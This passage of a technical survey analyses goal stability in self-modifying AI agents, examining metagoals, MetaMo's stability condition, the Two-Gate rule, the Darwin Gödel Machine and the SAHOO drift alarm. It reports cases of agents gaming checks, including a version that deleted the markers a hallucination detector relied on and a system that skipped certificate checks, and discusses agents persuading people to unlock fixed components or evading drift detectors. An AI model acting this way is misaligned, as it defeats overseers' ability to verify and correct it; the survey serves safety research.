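His first reason is that an agent's adaptable parts will often get around its fixed ones. But they could get around a metagoal too, and he concedes that self-modification might erode the metagoal's influence. His simplest version also depends on a fixed metagoal and a fixed metric. A fixed part can be worth having even if the agent can evade it, provided that evading it is harder than rewriting a changeable part.

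He also argues that human values are ambiguous and keep changing, so a precise copy of them would not form a coherent goal. This is a good reason not to freeze a list of values, but a designer could instead freeze a procedure, such as a limit on the pace of change or the user's right to correct the agent. A goal-stability metagoal also preserves whatever goals the agent has, including ambiguous ones.

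The agent could also ask, bribe or negotiate with the people around it to change a component that it cannot change itself. Any lock that people can open has this weakness, although requiring several people to approve each change makes persuasion harder and leaves a record. An agent that could persuade them all could presumably also persuade them to alter its metagoal.

Goertzel points out that adding guardians does not help unless they have suitable motives themselves. But a guardian with a narrow job, such as reporting whether the agent's stored goals have changed, needs good motives only for that job. If two guardians each miss 10% of bad changes and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad changes will get past both. The second guardian adds nothing if both are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes.

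### A reward for changing oneself

Ando (2025), in *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)*, proposes an agent that has a standing incentive to modify itself. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The agent tracks its confidence, its prediction error and the novelty of its experience, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the core of its internal reward is

$$f = \exp\bigl(\exp(1.2 \cdot \text{confidence} - 0.8 \cdot \text{error} + 0.6 \cdot \text{novelty})\bigr) - 1.$$

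This is about 1.3 at the suggested starting values of 0.5, 1 and 0, and about 29 at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Rewards from outside count for a tenth of their value, so a reward of 1 from an approving user adds 0.1.

The agent modifies itself when its internal state carries enough information about the outcomes it is predicting and the *gradient* of the reward is positive. The gradient lists the rates at which the reward rises with each quantity. In this formula, the rates are always positive for confidence and novelty and always negative for error. If "positive" means that every rate is positive, the agent therefore never modifies itself. If it refers to the gradient's overall size, the gradient condition always holds, so only the information threshold matters. In Ando's toy run of 150 steps, a small neural network crossed that threshold around step 18, and self-modification stayed active from then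 on.

The framework preserves goals by definition, because the agent never removes a goal from its list. The agent adds a new goal if it expects self-modification to improve its performance on that goal and an external "utility oracle" does not rate the goal as harmful. Ando assumes this oracle exists and argues that the list grows without limit, but the proof omits the oracle, which could reject every new goal. If the list did grow and the agent divided its effort equally among its goals, a goal that began as one of three would receive 0.1% of the effort once there were 1,000, so it would hardly affect what the agent did despite remaining on the list.

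Ando combines several conditions into a "safety invariant", a region of settings that the agent supposedly never leaves:

| Condition | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | The strength of the push behind one self-modification | True by construction, since the agent cuts off any excess |
| Toll | Running totals that start at 5% of critical thresholds | Ando offers a proof, but the claim is false as stated |
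| Reward mixing | The weight of outside rewards | A chosen limit, with a sketched proof that internal reward stays dominant |
| Reward buffers | The weights of bonuses for delayed success and random encouragement | Chosen limits, with a sketched proof that reward still tends upwards |

Clipping limits each step but not the total, so a hundred steps of 0.01 in the same direction still move the agent by 1. Ando also states that the agent's internal state stays within a fixed distance forever, but gives no argument for it.

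The claim that the toll's running totals are very unlikely to rise far above their starting values does not hold in general, because the increments are never negative and nothing makes their average zero. For a single total with increments of at most 0.01, Ando's formula gives a probability of at most e⁻²⁰⁰ that the total ever rises by more than 0.1. But if every increment is 0.01, the total is certain to pass that limit at the eleventh step.

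The limit on outside rewards prevents them from outweighing the internal drive. This is a strange safety condition, because if the user corrects the agent through outside rewards, the limit weakens those corrections.

The argument that self-modification improves the agent also has a gap. Ando assumes a limit on how fast ability can change as the agent's internal state changes, and derives a guaranteed minimum gain from it. But this limit only caps the size of a change, so an ability that never changes satisfies it, and the gain is then zero. A later theorem, on the long-run growth of ability, relies on this result. Its proof also uses a convergence theorem for quantities that tend to fall, just after Ando argues that the quantity in question tends to rise.

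Ando leaves the safety certificates for self-modifications, and the procedure for undoing a bad one, to Part II.

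## MetaMo: a stability condition for the whole motivational update

Goertzel's metagoals limit how an agent may change its goals. MetaMo, which Lian and Goertzel presented at the AGI-25 conference in August 2025, applies a similar limit to the agent's ordinary motivational cycle. According to Coinlive, Goertzel's organisation, SingularityNET, claimed in its announcement that MetaMo combines category theory, functional analysis and topology, and will help agents improve themselves safely, collaborate reliably and scale up through parallel subagents. Mikeda and Goertzel, whose conversational design builds on MetaMo, restate its core in simpler terms.

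### One state and two overgoals

In their account, the motivational state x is a pair. One half lists the agent's goals and the other its modulators, so the set of possible states is X = G × M. The agent updates this state in two steps. Appraisal, Ψ, works out what the situation means for the agent's motivation, and decision, D, chooses what to do about it. The whole update is

$$F = D \circ \Psi,$$

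which means "apply Ψ, then D". Category theory studies how maps combine in this way, but the stability condition needs only ordinary functions and a distance between states.

Suppose the research assistant gives the user's question a weight of 0.6 and has an arousal of 0.3. The user then writes that the meeting will start 20 minutes early. If appraisal raises arousal to 0.7 and decision raises the weight to 0.8, F maps the state (0.6, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.7).

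MetaMo places two *overgoals* above the ordinary goals. *Individuation* favours continuity, which means keeping a coherent identity, respecting safety limits and avoiding destabilising changes. *Transcendence* favours exploration, growth and revision. Goertzel's earlier paper on metagoals also describes the balance between these drives. Mikeda and Goertzel argue that an agent with only individuation would become rigid and useless, while one with only transcendence would become reckless and incoherent.

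The overgoals work partly through the modulators, since individuation strengthens cautious settings and transcendence strengthens exploratory ones. They can also affect reasoning. High transcendence might lead the assistant to look for analogies in distant fields, while high individuation would make it demand better evidence before accepting a conclusion. Neither overgoal checks whether the agent's present identity is good, so individuation would also protect a learned tendency to value speed too highly.

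### How much the extra term allows

As Mikeda and Goertzel give it, MetaMo's stability condition requires that, for some factor c below 1 and some tolerance ε, any two states x and y satisfy

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le \varepsilon + c\,d(x, y).$$

Without ε, this is the condition of the contraction mapping theorem. The extra term matters because an agent that chooses between separate actions can respond very differently to nearly identical states. A contraction rules out such jumps, but the relaxed condition allows jumps of up to ε.

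The price is that differences need not die out. Suppose two copies of the agent start a distance e₀ apart and receive the same inputs. After one update the gap is at most ce₀ + ε, and after n updates it is at most

$$c^n e_0 + \varepsilon(1 + c + \dots + c^{n-1}) = c^n e_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{1 - c^n}{1 - c}.$$

As n grows, cⁿ goes to zero and the upper bound on the gap approaches ε/(1 − c). With c = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

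| Updates | Largest possible gap, from 1 | Largest possible gap, from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.496 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 0.331 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 0.259 | 0.247 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The condition makes large differences shrink but allows a difference of 0.01 to grow seventeenfold in five updates. Mikeda and Goertzel say it prevents small disturbances from cascading into large differences in behaviour over a few cycles. That is true only if a gap of 0.25 is small and leads to similar behaviour.

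Whether 0.25 is small depends on the scale. Suppose every goal weight and modulator lies between 0 and 1, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any of them. With c = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the long-run gap is 1, the whole range. An update that leaves every state unchanged then meets the condition, although it damps nothing. Mikeda and Goertzel give no values for c or ε and do not specify the distance, so the condition does not yet guarantee any particular level of stability.

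A positive ε also removes the guarantee of a fixed point. Suppose the assistant sets the weight on the user's question to 0.525 whenever it is below 0.5, and to 0.475 otherwise. Any two results differ by at most 0.05, so the rule meets the condition. But the rule changes every weight, so it has no fixed point, and the assistant alternates between 0.525 and 0.475 forever.

There can also be many fixed points. A rule that leaves weights between 0.4 and 0.6 unchanged, and moves all others to the nearer end of that range, meets the condition with c = 0.8 and ε = 0.05. Every weight in the range is a fixed point. If F doesn't change, the condition guarantees that the agent eventually stays within a region about 0.25 wide. As with an exact contraction, the designer still has to check where that region is.

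### When the update itself changes

In a conversation, each message can change F. The derivation of the long-run gap still works if every version of F meets the condition with the same c, ε and distance. Two copies that receive the same messages then end up at most 0.25 apart, even if neither settles into a fixed state.

Self-modification is different because it can give two copies different update rules. Suppose only one copy rewrites its update rule, and let δ be the greatest distance between the states the two rules produce from the same starting state. Each update can now add δ as well as ε to the gap between the copies, so the long-run limit on the gap becomes (ε + δ)/(1 − c). With δ = 0.05, the limit doubles to 0.5.

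Repeated changes can move an agent much further. The rule F(x) = 0.8x + 0.1 settles at 0.5. If a self-modification raises the added term by 0.02, the rule settles at 0.6, and after five such modifications it settles at 1. Every version is an exact contraction with a factor of 0.8, so an agent that tested its successors only for stability would approve all five.

A self-modification could also make c larger than 1, because the condition restricts how F changes goals and modulators but not which new F the agent installs. If a designer included the agent's code in the state, a contraction would push agents with different code towards the same code, much as Goertzel's earlier operator would push agents towards the same goals.

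In *Goals That Grow Back*, a post from the AGI-26 conference in July 2026, Goertzel proposes measuring distance from a particular goal instead of distance between copies. An agent merely *stores* a goal if the system contains a sentence expressing it. It *possesses* the goal if its memories, habits and reasoning would rebuild a roughly equivalent goal that controls behaviour after someone deleted that sentence.

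Goertzel describes a number that is zero when the agent holds the goal securely and rises as damage accumulates. Drift stays below a fixed ceiling if, between changes, repair lowers this number by more than the next change and any accidental damage raise it. If repair removes 20% of the number in each round, and change plus damage then adds 0.05, a value of v becomes 0.8v + 0.05 after one round and levels off at 0.25 over many rounds, by the same arithmetic as MetaMo's gap. If repair instead removed a fixed 0.04 per round, the number would rise by 0.01 each round and by 1 over 100 rounds, though no single round would look dangerous.

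More time for repair allows larger changes. With two rounds of repair between changes, 64% of the reading remains, so each change could add 0.09 without raising the ceiling. Goertzel therefore wants a checkpoint that compares repair with expected disruption before every self-modification. A change that would pass today might fail tomorrow if the agent has not yet recovered from damage.

Goertzel says his earlier metagoal was already meant to pull an agent back towards its goals after a deliberate self-modification. The dial extends this to changes the agent doesn't choose, such as damage or forgetting. But a reader of the post objects that the pull could also undo justified corrections. For example, if the user lowers the weight on speed, a repair rule could find old memories in which speed was important and restore the earlier weight. The checkpoint wouldn't prevent this, because it compares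 the size of the disruption with the capacity for repair and doesn't test whether the change is right.

Goertzel's design contains a partial answer. When the agent changes a structure that a goal depends on, it has to supply a map from the old structure to the new one, which the repair rules use to determine where to reconnect. A legitimate correction could come with such a map and changes to the supporting memories, but someone would still have to decide which corrections are legitimate.

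Repair also uses attention. In Hyperon, repair processes compete for resources with everything else the agent does, so an adversary could weaken a goal by depriving its repair process of them, without changing the goal directly. Goertzel proposes guaranteeing repair a minimum budget outside the internal market.

Goertzel proposes to test the theory by copying an agent into a sandbox, deleting a goal's explicit statement, erasing the memories that support the goal and cutting its links to action. Experimenters could plot recovery time against damage to get a measure, then check it on kinds of damage they had held back. He expects to run these experiments soon, so it is not yet known whether any agent recovers in the way he describes.

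### Stable parts and an unstable whole

Because F consists of appraisal followed by decision, a designer can try to limit each step separately. A step's *sensitivity* is the largest factor by which it can multiply a difference. If appraisal has a sensitivity of 1.5 and decision has one of 0.6, a gap of 0.1 becomes at most 0.15 after appraisal and at most 0.09 after decision. The whole update therefore multiplies a difference by at most 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Appraisal can amplify small differences as long as decision shrinks them by more.

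Jumps combine differently, because decision scales the jump from appraisal before adding its own. If appraisal can add a jump of 0.02 and decision one of 0.04, the total is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.052. With a combined factor of 0.9, the long-run gap can be as large as 0.52, even though both jumps are small, because a factor so close to 1 removes their effects slowly.

Multiplying sensitivities works only for a chain without loops. Let g be the pressure from the assistant's main goal and m its arousal, both measured from their resting levels. Suppose they affect each other as follows:

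$$g_{t+1} = 0.5g_t + 0.6m_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = 0.6g_t + 0.5m_t.$$

Without the links between them, each part would be stable, losing half of any disturbance at every update. With the links, a disturbance of 0.1 in both parts becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.11 in each after one update. It keeps growing by a factor of 1.1 per update and exceeds 1 after 25 updates, so the combined system is unstable.

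This example supports MetaMo's decision to put the condition on the joint state, because testing goals and modulators separately would miss an instability that a test of the whole update would find. Parallel subagents have the same problem, since certifying each one as stable does not show that the group is stable.

A designer can stabilise the pair by weakening either link. If the links have strengths p and q, the growth factor is 0.5 + √(pq). Reducing one link from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the growth factor to about 0.85. OpenPsi's principle that modulators do not directly rewrite goals removes one link, but modulators can still affect goals through the user. High arousal might make the assistant send a hasty answer, and the annoyed user's reply then adds to the pressure from the goal. The designer can't simply set the strength of this indirect link to zero.

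The result of a stability test can also depend on how distance is measured. Suppose a goal loses half of any disturbance at each update, while arousal keeps half of its own disturbance and adds 1.2 times the goal's. A gap of 0.1 in the goal then produces a gap of 0.12 in arousal after one update, so the update is not a contraction if both gaps count equally, even though both disturbances eventually die out. If gaps in arousal count for only a quarter as much, the update is a contraction with a factor of 0.8. No change of scale would make the update a contraction for the pair with a growth factor of 1.1, because its disturbances grow.

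### Memory and the conversational version

Mikeda and Goertzel enlarge MetaMo's state to

$$X_t = (G_t, M_t, N_t, W_t, S_t, U_t),$$

which adds needs and models of the world, the agent itself and the user. They want these models to persist, so that the agent can tell a first-time visitor from someone it has talked to for months.

A contraction over this whole state would work against that aim. With c = 0.8 and ε = 0, only about 1% of any difference between two copies would remain after 20 updates with the same inputs. If one copy remembered the user and the other did not, the memory would have to fade or appear in both. The condition therefore makes more sense if it applies only to goals and modulators. But memories influence those too, so two copies with different histories can continue to differ in their goals and modulators, however strongly the rest of the system damps disturbances.

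The new version also changes what appraisal does. In the paper's summary of OpenPsi, appraisal updates the modulators, but in the conversational cycle the agent sets them before appraisal begins. A proof about the old appraisal step would not automatically apply to the new one.

### A smaller step in the same direction

The last of the ten stages limits the change in the agent's state. The rest of the cycle supplies a target state x*, and the agent moves part of the way towards it:

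$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha_t)x_t + \alpha_t x_t^*.$$

The step size α depends on the overgoals:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0(1 - g_{\text{Ind}}) + \beta_0\,g_{\text{Trans}},$$

where α₀ and β₀ are constants, and the agent keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose α₀ is 0.2, β₀ is 0.1, individuation is 0.75 and transcendence is 0.5. The step size is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so the state moves a tenth of the way to its target.

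Raising individuation to its maximum of 1 removes only the first term, so the step size is still 0.05. If transcendence also falls to 0, the state stops changing. CompanionAgent, the guide to meditation and reflection, includes both overgoals in its list of goals. If the blend applies to that whole list, the overgoals stop changing too, and the agent cannot leave this state through its own update.

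Small steps slow an unstable target map without always making it stable. Suppose x measures how far the assistant's focus has moved from its resting level, and the target is always 1.2 times the present value. With a step of 0.1,

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.1(1.2x_t) = 1.02x_t.$$

The value still grows, but it now takes 35 updates to double instead of about four. With step size α, each update multiplies the value by 1 + 0.2α, which is above 1 for any positive α. Blending does stabilise some maps that overshoot, such as one with a target of −1.5x, which without blending alternates in sign and moves further from zero at each update.

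| Target map | Factor without blending | Factor with a step of 0.1 | Effect of blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.2 | 1.02 | Slower divergence |
| −1.5x | −1.5 | 0.75 | Convergence instead of divergence |
| 0.8x | 0.8 | 0.98 | Slower convergence |

If hard limits keep all values between 0 and 1, values under the first map cannot grow forever. A value that starts at 0.1 reaches the upper limit after 117 updates with blending and 13 without it. The extra time is useful if somebody is monitoring the agent, but the agent still ends up at an extreme.

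Blending doesn't reduce MetaMo's limit on the long-run gap either. If the target map meets the condition with factor c and tolerance ε, and two copies of the agent use the same constant step α, the blended update has a factor of 1 − α(1 − c) and a tolerance of αε. For c = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, these are 0.98 and 0.005. The limit is still 0.005/0.02 = 0.25, because each jump is a tenth as large but the agent recovers from it a tenth as fast.

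This matters for the near ties described earlier, where one copy of CompanionAgent speaks and another stays silent. Suppose the student's different replies put the two target states 0.3 apart. Blending reduces the immediate jump to 0.03, but with a factor of 0.98 the long-run limit is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. The states only range from 0 to 1, so the condition gives no useful guarantee. Blending therefore does not prove that the scoring rule fits MetaMo's condition, and Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that this proof is missing.

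### From the condition to code

One version of the framework, MeTTaMo, is named after MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. A short note on the Hyperon forum, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, says the framework is meant to ensure stability, adaptability and ethical alignment, and directs readers to a code repository with user documentation. The note gives no test results.

The project also has an experimental Python version, SingularityNET's *MetaMo Prototype*, with 45 recorded changes and no formal release. A language model turns each request into signals such as urgency, complexity and ambiguity. A separate engine keeps goals, "anti-goals" and modulators from one turn to the next, and uses them to score seven actions, including answering, asking for clarification, searching and breaking the problem into steps. A second language model call then carries out the chosen action. The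 search and verification steps are simulated, but developers can replace them with real tools.

For testing, the program replays scripted conversations and prints the engine's internal values. According to its instructions, developers should adjust settings, run the conversations again and look for oscillations or drift in the anti-goals. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the documentation contains no mention of a test of MetaMo's inequality.

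A developer could test the condition fairly simply by starting two engines in slightly different states, giving them the same signals and measuring the gap before and after each update. The signals would have to be fixed, not just the request, because a language model may interpret the same request differently on two occasions. If a gap of 0.1 grew to 0.16, the engine would violate the condition for c = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, which allows at most 0.13. No number of passed tests would prove that the condition holds for every state and message.

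### Goals that contradict each other

MetaMo's overgoals conflict, and its blending formula turns the conflict into a step size. In *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, Goertzel proposes keeping such conflicts visible by using *paraconsistent logic*, in which a contradiction does not make every statement provable. His model has one axis from individuation to self-transcendence and another from acceptance (calm about outcomes) to compassion (working to improve them). Every situation is evaluated from four perspectives, each combining one end of the first axis with one end of the second.

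The model records evidence in *p-bits*, truth values that hold support and opposition separately. Suppose the assistant considers telling the user that the draft is poor. Strong evidence on both sides might give 0.9 for and 0.9 against, while a lack of evidence might give 0.1 for and 0.1 against. The difference between support and opposition is zero in both cases, but an agent that keeps both numbers can tell a dilemma from ignorance.

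Goertzel then represents these judgements as complex numbers, so that, like waves, they reinforce one another when they agree and cancel out when they conflict. He calls the resulting measure *resonance*. The agent should prefer actions on which the perspectives agree. Goertzel argues that an agent with high resonance would not want to manipulate people, because manipulation would conflict with the perspectives in which acceptance is a value.

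That conclusion depends on how each perspective judges the action. If the assistant mistakes a manipulative message for helpful encouragement, all four perspectives may support it and resonance will be high. When perspectives share a false belief, their agreement is not evidence that the action is right.

The model also fits awkwardly with MetaMo's stability condition. Goertzel treats individuation as a strange attractor, a pattern that a system keeps returning to without exactly repeating it, and in which small differences can grow. An exact contraction with unchanging inputs has no such pattern, because all its states converge to one point. MetaMo's ε could allow one, but with c = 0.8 and ε = 0.05 the whole pattern would have to fit within a width of 0.25.

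Goertzel calls the toy simulations of the model "existence proofs, not AGI implementations" and describes the sketches for Hyperon as preliminary. Such simulations can show that some set of equations produces the intended pattern, but not that an agent that learns and acts in the world would develop it, or behave well if it did.

In one of Goertzel's thought experiments, Nexus-5, an AI that guides the world economy, can either upgrade its intelligence at once, with a 2% risk of becoming unstable, or wait and face a comparable risk of destruction by terrorists. The upgrade cannot happen in stages, so MetaMo's blending could not slow it down by taking a step of 0.1. Goertzel accepts that a dilemma like this may have no option with high resonance, and that the agent still has to choose.

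## Self-modifying learners: statistical limits and measured drift

An agent can keep its goal and still lose the ability to learn from people who correct it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, treat this as a problem in statistics. Their agent may change five things about itself:

- its learning algorithm, including step sizes and when to stop training;
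- its representation, the family of rules from which it chooses;
- its architecture, the way information flows between its parts;
- its substrate, the machine and memory it runs on;
- its metacognition, the procedure that selects and approves edits.

Like the Gödel machine, this agent edits itself only after proving that the edit raises its utility, but it counts only the immediate gain.

### When evidence can still settle a question

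Suppose the research assistant accepts sources published in or after a cutoff year and rejects older ones. It can accept or reject any single source by changing the cutoff, but no cutoff accepts an older source while rejecting a newer one. A family of rules *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the family produces those labels. The *VC dimension* of a family is the size of the largest set it shatters, so cutoff rules have VC dimension 1.

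The lower this number, the more a given amount of evidence reveals. Take a family of dimension K and m examples drawn independently from a fixed source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's measured error differs from its true error by at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where c is a constant. If c is 1 and δ is 0.05, then 1,300 examples pin down every error to within 0.1 when K is 10, but only to within 0.28 when K is 100.

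A self-modifying agent can replace its family of rules. Wang and colleagues define G as the set of all rules in every family the agent could reach under its utility function. They prove that the agent's rules are learnable if and only if G has a finite VC dimension. "Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from.

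If the dimension of G is finite, applying the bound above to G once covers every version of the agent. If it is infinite, then for any m there are 2m cases that G shatters. If these cases are equally likely and each is labelled by a coin toss, a learner with m examples has seen at most half of them and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all cases wrong. More examples don't help, because G always shatters a larger set.

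The first version of the paper bounded each family separately, which is not enough. If every version of the assistant contains a single lookup table, each family has dimension 0, but the tables together may produce every possible labelling. The revised theorem fixes this by bounding the union of the families.

### How a useful edit weakens a correction

Suppose the assistant's library has 25 sources from each year from 1980 to 2019, and the user's real cutoff is 2000. The user marks 20 sources, two of them incorrectly. A plain cutoff can match only 18 of the marks, so the assistant allows exceptions to the cutoff. With k exceptions, the VC dimension is 2k + 1.

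| Exceptions allowed | VC dimension | Marks matched | What the marks determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18 of 20 | The cutoff, to within a few years |
| 2 | 5 | 20 of 20 | The cutoff, to within a few years |
| 20 | 41 | 20 of 20 | Nothing beyond the marked sources |

The user then moves the cutoff to 2010, withdraws the old marks on sources from the 2000s, and rejects five of those sources, including one from 2009. If the assistant can't store exceptions, it has to move its own cutoff to about 2010, which changes its verdict on about 250 sources. If it can store 20 exceptions, it can record the five corrections as exceptions and leave its cutoff where it was. It then agrees with every mark but is still wrong on about 245 sources.

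After the second exception, improving the fit no longer gives the assistant a reason to add more. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent may never stop adding capacity, but they assume that its utility function gives a small bonus for capacity itself and that there are always edits available that raise capacity without worsening the fit. Few designers would reward capacity directly, although a reward for versatility might have a similar effect.

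A learner can also lose the guarantee and still learn. Large neural networks have far more capacity than this theory would justify for their data, yet they often generalise well because training favours some of the rules that fit the data over others. An assistant with room for 20 exceptions that preferred to use as few as possible would still move its cutoff, since moving it takes two exceptions and leaving it takes seven. Wang and colleagues accept this. They claim that once capacity is unlimited, no guarantee covers all distributions.

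The other kinds of edit matter mostly because they change which rules the learner can reach. A new architecture changes the family of rules, and a new approval procedure filters it. A better learning algorithm cannot make a family of infinite dimension learnable. The substrate is an exception, because a weaker machine can make a family unlearnable even when its dimension is 1. For example, a computer with 1,000 memory states can distinguish at most 1,000 cutoffs, however many examples it receives.

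### The Two-Gate rule

To keep an agent on the safe side of the boundary, Wang and colleagues propose that it accept an edit only if the edit passes two tests. The first uses a validation set, which is separate from the training data:

$$\text{new validation error} \le \text{old validation error} - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The second test requires the new family to lie inside a fixed collection of rules whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that may grow with the number of training examples.

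With ε = 0.03 and τ = 0.01, an edit must lower a measured error of 0.20 to 0.13 or less to be accepted. The true error was then at least 0.17 before the edit and is at most 0.16 after it, so it fell by at least 0.01. If the true error starts at 0.20 and cannot go below 0.05, the agent can accept at most 15 edits.

The rule also guarantees that, given enough data, the final version does nearly as well as the best member of its final family. This guarantee is limited, because an agent that rejects every edit also meets it within the family it started with.

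An early version of the paper included experiments that the revised version omits. In one, agents fitted polynomial curves of increasing degree, up to 30, using 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. A "destructive" agent, which accepted any more complex curve as long as the training loss did not rise, had a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the Two-Gate agent. Because 35% of the labels were flipped at random, no rule could expect an error below 0.35.

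This is a good result for the rule, but the cap may not have contributed to it. The cap was 31, and a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has 31 coefficients. If the experimenters counted capacity this way, every candidate was within the cap and only the validation test could reject any. That test also relied on a conveniently small constant, c = 0.1, which makes ε about 0.075 and required the validation error to fall by more than 0.15. With c = 1, the error would have had to fall by more than 1.5, which is impossible because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

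### Does further training weaken correction?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call an agent *teachable* if it can still learn from corrections after modifying itself. They tested a small part of this idea by training one classifier to a fixed budget and another well beyond it, then giving both the same correction.

| Measure | Stopped at budget | Trained beyond it |
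|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Gain from correction on new cases | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the gain from correction fell by about 12%. But the reported spread around each gain was 0.003 to 0.004, several times the difference between the two gains. Correction had little effect on either classifier, since even the first gained only half a percentage point. The paper presents the study as a toy illustration, and the results are too weak to show that continued training makes agents harder to correct.

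The paper's argument exposes a gap in the Two-Gate rule, which sets a maximum for capacity but no minimum. An assistant that deleted publication dates to save memory would have less capacity and might pass both gates, but it could never learn a new cutoff year. Wang and colleagues propose adding a *learnability floor*. Before accepting an edit, the system would give the modified agent a fixed batch of corrections and reject the edit if the agent's behaviour changed too little. They would also reserve some adaptable capacity that ordinary optimisation could not use up.

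These results do not protect a goal. The Two-Gate rule measures error against labels, so if the user approves answers with false citations, the rule will accept edits that produce more of them. The theorem also assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution. When the user moves the cutoff from 2000 to 2010, the distribution of labels changes and the guarantee no longer applies directly, even though this is the kind of correction that matters for goals.

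The proof also requires that the agent either cannot change the approval procedure or can change it only in ways that preserve the cap. Goertzel expects a capable agent to get around fixed parts like this one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Current self-modifying agents rely on tests without the statistical safeguards. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with performance on programming tasks. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks one to edit its own code and tests the result. It keeps offspring that work, even if they score lower than their parents, because a weak version may lead to a strong one. The edits change the tools, prompts and workflow around the language model, which stays fixed.

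The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Part of such a gain can be luck, because the system picks the best of many versions. If 80 versions all had a true success rate of 40% and each attempted 60 tasks, the best would score about 55% on average. Luck worth about 15 percentage points could not explain a rise from 20% to 50%, but it shows why the Two-Gate rule requires a margin.

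A more serious problem appeared when the experimenters asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version removed the markers the detector relied on, so it scored well without fixing the fault. A capacity cap would not have prevented this, since deleting a marker adds no capacity; the detector had to be placed where the agent could not interfere with it.

By October 2026, researchers had made more of the improvement process editable. The survey by Pu and colleagues separates three kinds of lasting change. For example, a coding agent that submits untested patches might save an instruction to run tests first, which changes how it performs tasks. It might change the rule that selects its training examples, which affects how it learns. Or it might change the procedure that revises such rules. Pu and colleagues reserve the term *recursive self-improvement*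 for systems that also make the third kind of change and reuse the result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is not fully self-modifying, because its designers fixed the outer loop that picks parents and scores offspring. Hyperagents, the system that learned to skip certificate checks, can edit its own improvement procedure. Other recent systems evolve their exploration strategies or the software around the model.

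According to Pu and colleagues, research on reused improvement procedures has focused more on capability gains than on whether constraints survive and people can still intervene. They also cite work in which a system's acceptance scores rose while its correctness on outside tests fell, and other work in which adding skills made an agent worse at finding the right one.

### SAHOO: a drift alarm for repeated revision

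*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to warn designers when an agent that repeatedly revises its work starts to drift from its goal. The paper tests it on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using 63 tasks from each of three benchmarks. These cover Python programming, questions that invite common misconceptions, and school mathematics. The model answers, the system evaluates the answer and lists its faults, and the model tries again, for up to 20 cycles.

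The system compares each answer with the model's first one using a *Goal Drift Index*:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,D_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,D_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,D_{\text{format}} + 0.29\,D_{\text{distribution}}.$$

The first term is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, where the similarity is between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The second compares word frequencies. The third compares features such as length, lists and blocks of code. The last compares recent embeddings as a group with the original ones. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using a small set of tasks that people labelled for drift.

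The system stops if the index passes the threshold or an answer breaks every constraint. It also stops if the risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles. The constraints include valid syntax and permitted imports for code, and no fabrication or overconfidence for factual questions.

| Tasks | Quality, first to last | Mean drift index | Constraints satisfied |
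|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 100% |
| Factual questions | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 98.7% |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 100% |

All 170 constraint violations occurred on the factual questions, and 91 of them were fabrications. This suggests that repeated revision is riskier where a fluent answer can be mistaken for a true one. But Sahoo and colleagues did not run the model without the safeguards, so they cannot show that the safeguards reduced drift or violations.

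Some of the figures also conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18. It attributes 117 drops in quality to a single task, although no task ran for more than 20 cycles.

The index measures changes in text, which may have little to do with goals. If the assistant changes "this drug is safe" to "this drug is unsafe" in a long answer, the index hardly moves. If it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, the index rises. A complete change of subject might not set off the alarm. Embeddings of unrelated texts often have a cosine similarity near zero, which contributes 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19, and an entirely different vocabulary adds 0.12. If the format stays the same, the total is 0.31 plus the weighted distribution term. Before weighting, that term would have to exceed about 0.45 for the index to pass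 the alarm threshold of 0.44.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures distance from the starting behaviour, so a model that starts out misaligned can score well by staying that way. They also warn that a system designed to evade the detector might succeed. The constraints come closer to checking a goal, but they cover only the parts of it that someone has written down.

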